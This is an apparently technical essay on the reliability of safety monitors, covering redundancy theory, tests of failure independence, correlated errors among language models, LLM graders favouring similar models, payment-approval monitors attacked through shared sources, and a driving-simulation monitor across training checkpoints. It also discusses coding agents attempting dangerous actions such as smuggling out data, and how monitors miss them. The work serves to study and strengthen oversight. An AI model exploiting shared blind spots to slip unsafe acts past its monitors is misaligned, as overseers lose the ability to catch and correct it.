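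Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents on Airbus aircraft. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered a reset of the aircraft's electronics, and their main instrument displays went blank. The monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. In 2005, two engines on an A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was checking the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. The designers may have added this rule to prevent false alarms.

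The monitor on Flight 903 met its specification, so proving that it did would not have helped. A monitor can be perfect only with respect to a chosen property, such as a roll rate below 40 degrees per second. How well that property corresponds to a real fault varies by situation, so Littlewood and Rushby treat the correspondence as a matter of reliability rather than perfection. A limit that works in ordinary flight can be wrong in a stall, so the monitor's reliability again depends on the mix of situations it encounters.

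### Why learned monitors seldom qualify

Evidence for perfection comes from a very simple design, a formal specification and a mechanically checked proof. Some tools can also generate a provably correct monitor from a formally stated property. Comparable evidence isn't available for a language model that reviews commands, because nobody has formally defined when a vague request authorises an action, and a large neural network is far too complicated to check by inspection. A single miss also disproves perfection. Claude Code's reviewer missed 116 planted commands, so its probability of imperfection is 1, and the theorem gives the same limit as it would with no monitor.

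*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it is reasonable to keep machine learning out of a monitor's guard, the part that makes the check, even when the sensors supplying it use machine learning. The guard needs more assurance than the sensors, and machine learning rules out some engineering techniques that could provide it. The templates also call for analyzing whether the sensors and guard could fail together, for example because they rely on similar input data.

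For a coding agent, a sandbox that blocks all network connections is a better candidate for perfection than a language model, because an engineer might be able to verify that no data can leave over the network. But that property covers only a small part of what the reviewer has to judge, and an agent that needs the network for its work can't use such a sandbox.

### Weaker claims than perfection

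Even for a simple component, tests can't establish perfection. A long run without failures is what one would expect from a perfect component, but also from one that fails once in a billion demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore call a component "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is below some very small figure ε. For a reactor that makes about 100 demands on its protection system over fifty years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failures. If *p*B is now the probability that the component is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes:

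P(both channels fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B + ε × (1 − *p*B)

The extra term covers the case in which the component is quasi-perfect. Its probability of failure is then at most ε, so the probability that both channels fail together is also at most ε.

Failure-free tests can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, but it may take a great many of them. In one illustration, ε is one in a million and the component starts with a 22% chance of being perfect. The upper limit on *p*B is 78% after one test, 74% after 100,000 and 0.014% after ten million.

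Unlike perfection, quasi-perfection depends on the mix of situations, because ε is a failure rate over that mix. A monitor that fails only in a region that accounts for one case in ten million is quasi-perfect at an ε of one in a million, but it is no longer quasi-perfect when that region becomes common.

Littlewood and Povyakalo return to two components that both certainly have faults. They had met engineers who multiplied cautious failure rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for two channels and claimed 10⁻⁶ for the system, expecting the caution to make up for any dependence. To make this reasoning rigorous, they ask an assessor for the probability *d* that failures are worse than independent, meaning that the joint failure rate is higher than the product of the two separate rates. At worst, the joint rate equals the smaller of the separate rates with probability *d*, and their product otherwise:

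expected joint rate ≤ (1 − *d*) × E[*a*] × E[*b*] + *d* × min(E[*a*], E[*b*])

For the coding agent that makes one dangerous attempt in 10,000 calls, 10% doubt raises the expected number of undetected dangerous acts from 1.1 to about 2 per 100,000 calls.

Running the two components together without a joint failure reduces the doubt *d*. If each component fails once in 1,000 demands and *d* starts at 10%, the expected joint failure rate is at most about 10⁻⁴. After 2,000 demands without a joint failure, that upper bound falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and *d* is below 4%. Supporting a claimed joint failure rate of 10⁻⁶ can take far more testing. If the components' failure rates are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, it takes 43,667 failure-free demands when *d* starts at 10%, but only 1,055 when it starts at 1%.

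So the result depends heavily on a number that assessors have little evidence for. Littlewood and Povyakalo found only one data point, which comes from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Statistical tests there rejected "not worse than independent" for 23 of 162 pairs of programs, or 14%. The true share may be higher, since a test can fail to reject a false hypothesis. Littlewood and Povyakalo also caution that the programs were not comparable to real safety-critical software.

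The doubt also applies to a particular mix of situations. In the two-region example, testing in the first region could have removed almost all doubt about that region without giving any reassurance about deployment.

### Monitors derived from a model of the system

Engineers who know how a system moves between states can use that knowledge to build a monitor that covers states no test has visited. *Model-Bounded Monitoring of Hybrid Systems* (Waga, André and Hasuo, 2021) gives the example of two vehicles that drive close together and report their positions to a remote server every ten seconds. The monitor has no data from between reports, so it uses a "bounding model", which sets limits on how the vehicles can move, to calculate everywhere they could have been. Their possible positions do not overlap during the first ten seconds, so the vehicles can't have touched. The possible positions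 do overlap during the next ten seconds, so the monitor raises an alarm, which may be false.

Waga and colleagues prove that if the monitor raises no alarm, the vehicles were safe. The proof applies to each journey separately, so it holds however often each situation occurs. But the bounding model must include everything the vehicles can do. If a vehicle can slow down more sharply than the model allows, the monitor may miss a collision.

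Many systems also behave partly at random and have noisy sensors. For these, Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023) derive a monitor that reports the probability of staying safe, in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. They tested it on two simulated water tanks that share one supply and must not run empty or overflow. Before the system runs, software divides the possible water levels into small intervals and builds a simplified model that permits every move the tanks can make between them. For each starting state, it calculates the lowest probability that the model stays safe over the next ten steps and stores the result in a table. During operation, an estimator uses the noisy sensor readings to assign a probability to each possible state. The monitor looks up these states in the table and reports their average safety probability, weighted by how likely each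 state is.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that these reports are conservative. Among the occasions when the monitor reports a safety probability of *p*, the system stays safe in at least a fraction *p* of them. The proof makes three assumptions:

- In every state, the true probability of staying safe is at least the figure in the table.
- The estimator is calibrated, so that states to which it assigns a probability of 30% occur 30% of the time.
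- For anyone who knows the true state, the monitor's report carries no further information about whether the system will stay safe.

The proof splits the probability of safety according to the true state *s*:

P(safe | report *p*) = sum over *s* of P(safe | *s*, report *p*) × P(*s* | report *p*)

If the report adds no information about safety once the true state is known, the first factor is P(safe | *s*), which is at least the figure in the table. If the estimator is calibrated, the second factor equals the estimator's probability for *s*. The sum is therefore at least *p*, the weighted average that the monitor reported. This requires the estimator to be calibrated among occasions with the same report, not just overall.

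The assumption about the report's information can fail when the monitor and the controller share an estimator, as they do in the water tanks. Suppose a faulty sensor makes a nearly full tank look half empty. The monitor then reports that the tank is safe, and the controller may keep filling it. Among equally full tanks, those reported safe would be more likely to overflow, and the guarantee could fail.

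In the experiment, the monitor distinguished safe from unsafe situations almost as well (AUROC 0.867) as a version that had the true water levels (0.870). Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the estimator's probabilities may contain information about how accurate it will be in the near future. If they are right, the report carries information beyond the true state, contrary to the assumption.

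The reports were still accurate. Over 500 simulated runs, 74 of which ended with a tank empty or overflowing, they differed from the observed frequencies by about 0.25 percentage points on average. But the same simulator produced both these runs and the data for the model, so the experiment did not include distribution shift. Cleaveland and colleagues also could not prove that the table's figures were low enough. The simplified model covers every movement of the water, but its figures for sensor and estimator errors come from 100 simulated runs and represent average behaviour.

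### When the model is wrong

Operators will notice the false alarms caused by a model that overstates danger, but they may not notice the misses caused by one that understates it. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. They learned models from simulated runs and compared the resulting monitors with an ideal one that used the true probabilities. Some models had a single estimate for each probability of moving from one state to another. In a task where one robot observes another, the monitor using these estimates rated the risk too low in almost half of the runs, though usually by a small amount. Other models had a range for each probability. The monitor using these ranges assumed the values within them that gave the highest risk, and it almost never rated the risk too low.

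Ranges were especially useful in a task with regions that the simulated runs seldom reached. Single estimates in those regions rested on very few samples and could be far from the truth, so the monitor that used them sometimes rated a high-risk run as low-risk. The monitor that used ranges was more cautious there because the lack of data kept its ranges wide.

The method has difficulty with large systems. On an aircraft landing task with 21,520 states, it did not finish within the 12-hour limit. A coding agent has far more states, so guarantees of this kind are much more realistic for vehicles and industrial plants than for coding agents.

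The guarantee also requires the model to contain the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables in a game of snakes and ladders, even the monitor with ranges rated the risk too low in a substantial number of runs. Wide ranges cover only uncertainty about how often the events in the model occur, so they do not account for events that the model leaves out, just as extra tests of known kinds do not reduce *e*.

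## Tests of independence and what they have found

The bounds above replace an unknown covariance with an assumption. A developer can also test how independent a monitor is, but each of the three meanings of independence needs its own test. To test structural independence, developers audit the parts that the monitor and the system share. To test verdict independence, they keep the record fixed, change the model behind it, and check whether the verdict changes. To test failure independence, they compare the monitor's miss rate on planted unsafe acts with its miss rate on the system's own unsafe acts. This last test bears most directly on reliability in deployment and is the hardest to do well.

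### Auditing shared parts and common causes

An auditor lists everything the monitor and the monitored system each depend on, then looks for overlaps. For a coding agent and its reviewer, the lists would include the base model, the training data, the supplier, the written instructions and the files each one reads. The auditor also has to look for common causes of failure, which can disable two components that share no parts. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

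An audit can be done without examples of unsafe acts, but it relies on documents that may be incomplete. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two of the models, one from Google and one from the software company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so an auditor working from public documents would probably have counted them as separate.

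An auditor also can't tell from a list of overlaps how much each one matters. In experiments described below, small vision networks failed together about as often whether or not they shared an architecture, but a shared source of evidence largely determined which payment monitors failed together.

### Changing the model behind a fixed record

In an intervention test, the tester replays a stored record to the monitor with different models acting as the agent, for instance the versions before and after retraining. If verdict independence holds, the monitor should give each record the same verdict regardless of the model.

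This result is guaranteed if the monitor receives only the record, so the test is useful for finding channels that the designers overlooked. For example, the monitor might also receive the agent's response time, a model name in the metadata, or private reasoning that the software was supposed to remove. The tester has to present each record exactly as the monitor would receive it in deployment, because Khullar and colleagues found that moving an action to another turn of the conversation could change the verdict.

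If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same input, the tester needs to run it only once per record and model. If swapping the model changes no verdict on 3,000 independently drawn records, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such records whose verdict would change is about 0.1%. Language-model monitors often give different verdicts on the same record, so the tester has to run each combination of record and model several times and compare how often the monitor raises an alarm.

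Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test of conditional independence can work in general. A developer with a large collection of logs might want to use such a test instead of running the experiment, to check whether verdicts still depend on the model version once the record is taken into account.

Their theorem applies to tests of whether two quantities, *X* and *Y*, are independent given a third, *Z*, that varies continuously. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time in every case where *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. Such a test does no better than reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

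*X* and *Y* might both follow a very fine pattern in *Z*, which makes them look linked even if they are independent at each exact value of *Z*. A continuous *Z* never takes the same value twice, so the analyst can't compare cases that match exactly. In the logs, for example, a new version of the agent may write longer commands, and the monitor may flag long commands more often. The verdicts then differ between versions even though they depend only on the record. An analyst who hasn't accounted for length would wrongly conclude that the monitor responds to the version itself.

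If *Z* takes only a few values, the analyst can test each value separately and the theorem doesn't apply. Text is also discrete, but long records hardly ever repeat, so the analyst faces much the same problem and has to assume something about how verdicts vary between similar records. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts *X* from *Z* and *Y* from *Z*, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid only if both predictions are accurate enough. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) reports that popular tests also fail often in practice, for reasons that the theorem does not seem to explain.

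A tester can avoid this problem by assigning models to records at random. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when the distribution of *X* given *Z* is known. If a coin toss decides which of two models is assigned to each record, that distribution is known exactly, because each model has a 50% chance whatever the record contains. A small experiment of this kind can therefore be more trustworthy than a very large collection of logs.

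### Comparing planted acts with the system's own

Passing the intervention test does not establish a monitor's miss rate, because a different model may produce records that are harder to judge. The failure test measures that rate directly. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of planted unsafe acts, and reviewers then find 200 unsafe acts that the agent committed unasked. If the monitor missed these at the planted rate, we would expect 10 misses, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.1. If it missed 20, the excess would be 10 / 3.1, or about 3.2 standard deviations. At the planted rate, 20 or more misses would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so this result would be strong evidence that the planted rate does not apply to the agent's own acts.

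Two misses among 20 acts would give the same miss rate of 10% but hardly any evidence. The probability of at least two misses at the planted rate is

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.26

so this would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The number of acts that testers need depends on how large a difference they want to detect. The following figures give an 80% chance of detecting a higher miss rate when the planted rate is 5% and the test has a 5% chance of a false positive:

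| True miss rate on the system's own acts | Own acts needed |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | about 570 |
| 10% | about 170 |
| 15% | about 50 |
| 29%, as in the two-region example | about 14 |

Testers can therefore easily detect large failures of independence once they have some of the system's own unsafe acts. But an agent that commits one unsafe act in every 10,000 tool calls must make about 1.7 million calls to produce 170 unsafe acts.

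These calculations treat the 5% miss rate as exact, although it also comes from a finite test. If the monitor missed 50 of 1,000 planted acts, the excess in the first example falls from 3.2 to about 2.8 standard deviations. If it missed 5 of 100, the excess falls to about 1.5 standard deviations, which is weak evidence even with 200 of the agent's own acts.

The greatest practical difficulty is finding the misses, because the monitor raised no alarm about them. Suppose reviewers in the first example find all 180 acts that the monitor caught but only half of the 20 it missed. They would calculate a miss rate of 10 / 190, or 5.3%, and wrongly conclude that the monitor does as well on the agent's acts as on the planted ones. A random sample of unflagged actions would avoid this bias, but it would have to be very large. With one unsafe act per 10,000 calls and a 10% miss rate, reviewers would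 find about one miss per 100,000 calls.

Anthropic found that Claude Code's reviewer missed a larger share of real dangerous actions than of synthetic ones. This amounts to an informal failure test, although the synthetic cases covered only attempts to smuggle out data. The comparison with real cases is just as necessary for probes trained on planted behaviour.

### How much a pass proves

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that the miss rates are equal. If the monitor misses 10 of the agent's 200 acts, the same 5% rate as on planted acts, the 95% interval for its true miss rate still runs from about 2.4% to 9%. If it misses 1 of 20, the interval extends to about 25%.

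A developer who wants to multiply two small failure rates needs much stronger evidence than this. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, worked out how much. They consider two components that each fail with a small probability *p* and whose failures have correlation ρ, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The joint failure rate is then approximately

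ρ*p* + *p*²

If two components each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are uncorrelated, they fail together once in a million cases. A correlation of 0.01 raises this to about 11 in a million. To justify multiplying the two failure rates, the developer has to show that the correlation is no larger than about the failure rate of each component, here 0.001.

The error in an estimated correlation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of cases, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes roughly three to four million cases. But three million cases without a joint failure would be enough to show directly, with 95% confidence, that the components fail together less than once in a million cases. Proving independence therefore requires a test as large as the one the developer hoped to avoid by multiplying the components' failure rates.

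Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* also argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require. It argues that subjective arguments are too weak to justify taking independence as an axiom.

Even unlimited testing would cover only the tested region, and dependence may appear only when deployment goes beyond it, as in the two-region example. The intervention test has the same limit, since a monitor might respond to a hidden signal only in kinds of records that nobody replayed. An audit goes somewhat further, but it may miss common causes that act only in unusual conditions, such as fog thick enough to degrade both a camera and a LiDAR sensor.

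### Programs from separate teams

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of failure independence. They gave students at two American universities a specification for a simple anti-missile program, which uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

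Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if failures were independent. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) puts that figure at 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs.

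About half of the faults involved more than one program, and those that Knight and Leveson analysed affected programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but missed one of the possible arrangements. One program with this fault failed 231 times, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson attribute these errors to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that separate teams have trouble with the same inputs.

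The experiment covered a single application, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson did not claim that redundant programs are useless, but some supporters of the method criticised them anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused those critics of misdescribing their work. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor changes to the development environment would probably do little to prevent the shared ones.

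*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI agents in place of the students. Combinations of five coding products, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial 200 tests. On one million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Shape of Code repeated the calculation for each language and found a larger excess. The Pascal programs had 426 joint failures, compared with 6 expected.

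Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A specification can therefore be a shared cause of failure even when the products, models and languages all differ. The equivalent for a monitor might be a vague safety policy that both the monitor and the agent it reviews have to interpret.

Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took the majority result. Mean failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have had less than one failure per million inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira, 2026) found a similar shortfall on 224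 programming problems with twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have given, and groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether neural networks fail more independently when they have less in common. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects in images, and varied the training data, the architecture and the random starting weights. When both networks in a pair had the same training data, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training data lowered this to between 0.57 and 0.66. Changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference.

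The researchers also tried rewarding networks for not repeating each other's errors. A mild reward reduced the correlation between their errors to about 0.5 and slightly improved the pair's combined accuracy. A very strong reward reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. It is easy to make networks' errors less correlated if they are allowed to make more of them, but that doesn't help someone building a monitor.

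Giving the networks different information worked better. When five networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25, without any special training. That experiment used different images and less accurate networks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. These networks were also very small and their tasks simple, but later studies of far larger language models also find that models from different developers share many errors.

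Kim and colleagues analysed two public collections of exam answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. They measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. In the smaller collection, the models agreed 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would produce agreement a third of the time. In the larger one, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

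Failure independence is mainly about how often two models are wrong at the same time. Two models could seldom be wrong together and still choose the same wrong answer whenever they were. Such agreement matters for a monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the system's, because the monitor will accept a wrong answer that matches its own. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model to grade others without an answer key. Graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

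Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this bias extends to similar models from other companies. They had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. To measure how similar two models were, they compared the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

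The correction is needed because accurate models often agree simply because both are right. In the simplest version, which counts only whether each model is right or wrong, two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of questions, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this version by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

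All nine graders favoured models similar to themselves. The correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the grader still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the model's accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

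Both studies also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, this held even after they accounted for shared developers. If the trend continues, upgrading both an agent and its monitor may make each fail less often but make their remaining failures overlap more. Multiplying the two new failure rates would then understate how often both fail together by a larger factor than before.

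These numbers can't be applied directly to safety monitors, because exam questions aren't unsafe acts and a monitor can often recognise a mass deletion without being able to do the agent's work. The exam results make a positive covariance more plausible, especially where judging an action requires the same knowledge as choosing it, but they are weak evidence of its size for a particular agent and reviewer.

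### Predicting which models will fail together

A developer choosing a monitor would like to know which candidates are likely to share the agent's blind spots before either has committed an unsafe act. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how different the models' writing was with a file compressor. A compressor shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when it compresses them together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, the distance between two texts is

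[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

This distance is close to 0 if the second text adds nothing new and close to 1 if the two share no patterns. Some of it reflects only how often each character occurs, so Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on randomly shuffled versions of the texts and removed the part that the shuffled versions could explain. What remained reflected the order of the characters.

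They compared these distances with errors on ten separate benchmarks, across all 703 pairs of models. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers. The score for shared errors, where 0 is the level expected by chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in meaning barely predicted shared errors on their own, with scores of 0.141 among the most similar pairs and 0.139 among the most different.

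The relationship between distance and shared errors was consistent but weak. After controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models by distance makes a combined system more reliable. The measure might help a developer shortlist monitors, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

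### Shared evidence in payment approval

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studied groups of monitors on a task much closer to what monitors do in deployment. An AI agent proposed to pay a supplier, and twelve monitors checked the payment. Four small language models each ran as three separate monitors. One read the invoice email, another read the company's own record of the supplier, and the third read the supplier's web portal. Each monitor compared the proposed payment with its source and either approved or rejected it. Zanolini exposed the monitors to a wide range of attacks, some meant to get fraudulent payments approved and others to get correct ones blocked.

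After a pilot study, Zanolini fixed the hypotheses and pass criteria, then ran the main experiment on new payments. The groups of monitors that reliably approved a fraud together always read the same source. Across all pairs of monitors, the rate of joint failure had a rank correlation of 0.698 with sharing a source, but only 0.010 with sharing a model family.

Part of this result follows from the design, because only models that read a source were exposed to any false content in it. But the design did not guarantee that all four model families would fail together on a corrupted source, or that no other route would reliably lead to wrong approvals. A smaller follow-up, without hypotheses fixed in advance, found the same pattern in the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, whose results matched on 1,019 of 1,020 checks. Having three models from three companies read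 the same document therefore added almost no protection over using one, although an auditor who looked only at suppliers would have called the models independent.

An attack could make eight to ten of the twelve monitors block correct payments, across several model families and all three sources. A monitor can therefore share its false alarms with many more monitors than it shares its misses with, so testers have to measure the two kinds of error separately.

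Joint errors on ordinary payments did not usefully predict joint errors under attack. The rank correlation between the two was −0.113 in the main experiment. A developer who tested monitors on ordinary payments and chose those that rarely failed together would not have learned which ones an attacker could mislead together.

The pattern suggests combining monitors by counting sources instead of votes. Zanolini's rule allows a payment only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. Both rules allowed about 0.1% of frauds. A simple majority vote would have blocked 57% of correct payments, because so many monitors could wrongly reject the same payment.

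Zanolini had also predicted that the monitors could withstand the worst combination of attacks. This requires that, after any attack on a correct payment, the monitors still approving it do not all share a source. If they do, their approvals look the same as those for a fraud backed by a false document, and no rule can allow the correct payment while stopping the fraud. One attack left only two monitors approving, and both read the invoice, so Zanolini reports that the prediction failed for the twelve monitors.

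Adding a conventional program that compares the payment's fields with the company's record made the condition hold again against every attack in the experiment. The program compares account numbers and doesn't interpret free text, so it errs only if the record is false. But many decisions have no fields to compare, and all of these results come from invented payments in one type of task. The two-source rule also fails if an attacker corrupts two sources, and sources that draw on the same record count as only one.

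## A driving simulation: one monitor, five stages of training

The tests described so far compare components at a single point in time, but developers retrain systems and often keep the old monitor. To study the effect of retraining, Terrosi and colleagues paired one unchanging monitor with five successive versions of a neural network that drove a simulated car. The monitor was structurally independent of the network, and every version faced the same scenarios. Any change in the monitor's coverage, apart from chance, therefore came from a change in how the network drove.

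### The car and its monitor

The car drove through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single network controlled it, turning sensor readings directly into driving commands. The network learned through reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour those that earned higher rewards. Terrosi and colleagues saved the network at five points in its training, called checkpoints.

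The monitor was a conventional program with no machine learning. It compared two successive scans from its own LiDAR sensor to estimate how fast the car was approaching objects ahead, and triggered emergency braking if the remaining distance was too short.

Terrosi and colleagues sort outcomes into four classes. If the controller is driving safely, the outcome is "safe" when the monitor does not intervene and a "false alert" when it does. If the controller is about to crash, the outcome is "mitigation" when the monitor prevents the crash and an "accident" when it does not. An accident can occur because the monitor failed to detect the obstacle, or because it braked but the car still hit the obstacle. Coverage is the share of would-be crashes that end in mitigation, so alarms that come too late to prevent a crash do not count toward it.

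### Replaying the same crash

The 2,400 test scenarios combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The default level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. Each version of the controller first drove every scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or reached its destination.

Driving the routes again with the monitor switched on would not have been a fair test. A false alarm early in the trip might slow the car, so that it never encountered the pedestrian it had hit the first time. A crash avoided by luck would then look like one the monitor had prevented.

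Terrosi and colleagues instead recorded the controller's commands and replayed them exactly. During the replay, they logged the monitor's alerts but kept it from braking until two seconds before the recorded crash. They chose two seconds to allow time for detection and braking at the car's top speed of 50 km/h. If the monitor then prevented the crash, they counted a success and ended the run. They counted every earlier alert as a false alarm.

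### Safer driving, lower coverage

These are the results for default traffic and for twice as many vehicles:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default traffic** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monitor's coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
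| **Twice as many vehicles** | | | | | |
| Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Monitor's coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

The monitor made every version of the car safer. But between checkpoints 2 and 5 in default traffic, the controller's own crash rate fell by 42% while coverage fell from 76% to 57%, so the car with its monitor crashed about as often as before. With twice as many vehicles, the controller's own crash rate fell by 26% between the same checkpoints, but the car with its monitor crashed 18% more.

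A developer who still relied on the miss rates measured at checkpoint 2 would have underestimated the crash rate at checkpoint 5 by 39%. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the car with its monitor crashed 0.174 times per km there. Multiplying that controller's crash rates by the old miss rates gives 0.107.

A check at checkpoint 2 might have been reassuring. The controller's crash rate in default traffic had nearly halved since checkpoint 1 and coverage had not changed, so multiplying the new crash rate by the old miss rate would have given the right answer. At checkpoint 3, the controller drove worse than at checkpoint 2 and coverage was also lower, so coverage did not simply fall as driving improved. From checkpoint 4 to checkpoint 5, coverage fell but the car as a whole became safer at every traffic level.

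### Which crashes the training removed

In default traffic, the checkpoint 2 controller would have crashed 500 times per 1,000 km without the monitor. The monitor could prevent 380 of those crashes but not the other 120. At checkpoint 5, the controller would have crashed 290 times, and the monitor could prevent 165 of those crashes but not the other 125. The controller had improved by avoiding crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, while the number that the monitor could not prevent barely changed.

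With twice as many vehicles, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from about 517 to 306 per 1,000 km, while those it could not prevent rose from about 173 to 204. Training that only removed crashes could not have made the car with its monitor less safe. Unless the increase is due to chance, the controller must also have begun to crash in new ways that the monitor could not prevent. Popov and Strigini had predicted this pattern for checkers in general.

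Terrosi and colleagues do not break the crashes down by type, so we can only guess why the remaining ones were harder. A monitor that tracks objects ahead of the car would presumably do badly when something comes from the side. The later controllers may also have driven faster, which would leave less room to brake in the last two seconds.

At checkpoint 5, doubling the number of vehicles raised the controller's crash rate from 0.29 to 0.51 per km, but the monitor's coverage rose slightly, from 57% to 60%. So an assessor can't infer how well a monitor will work in a situation from how hard that situation is for the controller.

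### How firm the result is

The published figures have no error bars, but a rough calculation shows that chance is unlikely to explain the fall in coverage from 76% to 57%. Each controller drove 600 runs at each traffic level, with at most one crash per run. If every run ended in a crash, the fall would be about seven standard errors. If only 100 runs per controller did, it would still be almost three.

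The evidence that the whole car became less safe is weaker. Even with 600 crashes for each controller, the 18% increase would be only about 1.6 standard errors. The car with its monitor crashed 4% to 18% more at checkpoint 5 than at checkpoint 2 at all four traffic levels, which makes chance a less plausible explanation, but all four comparisons involve the same two networks.

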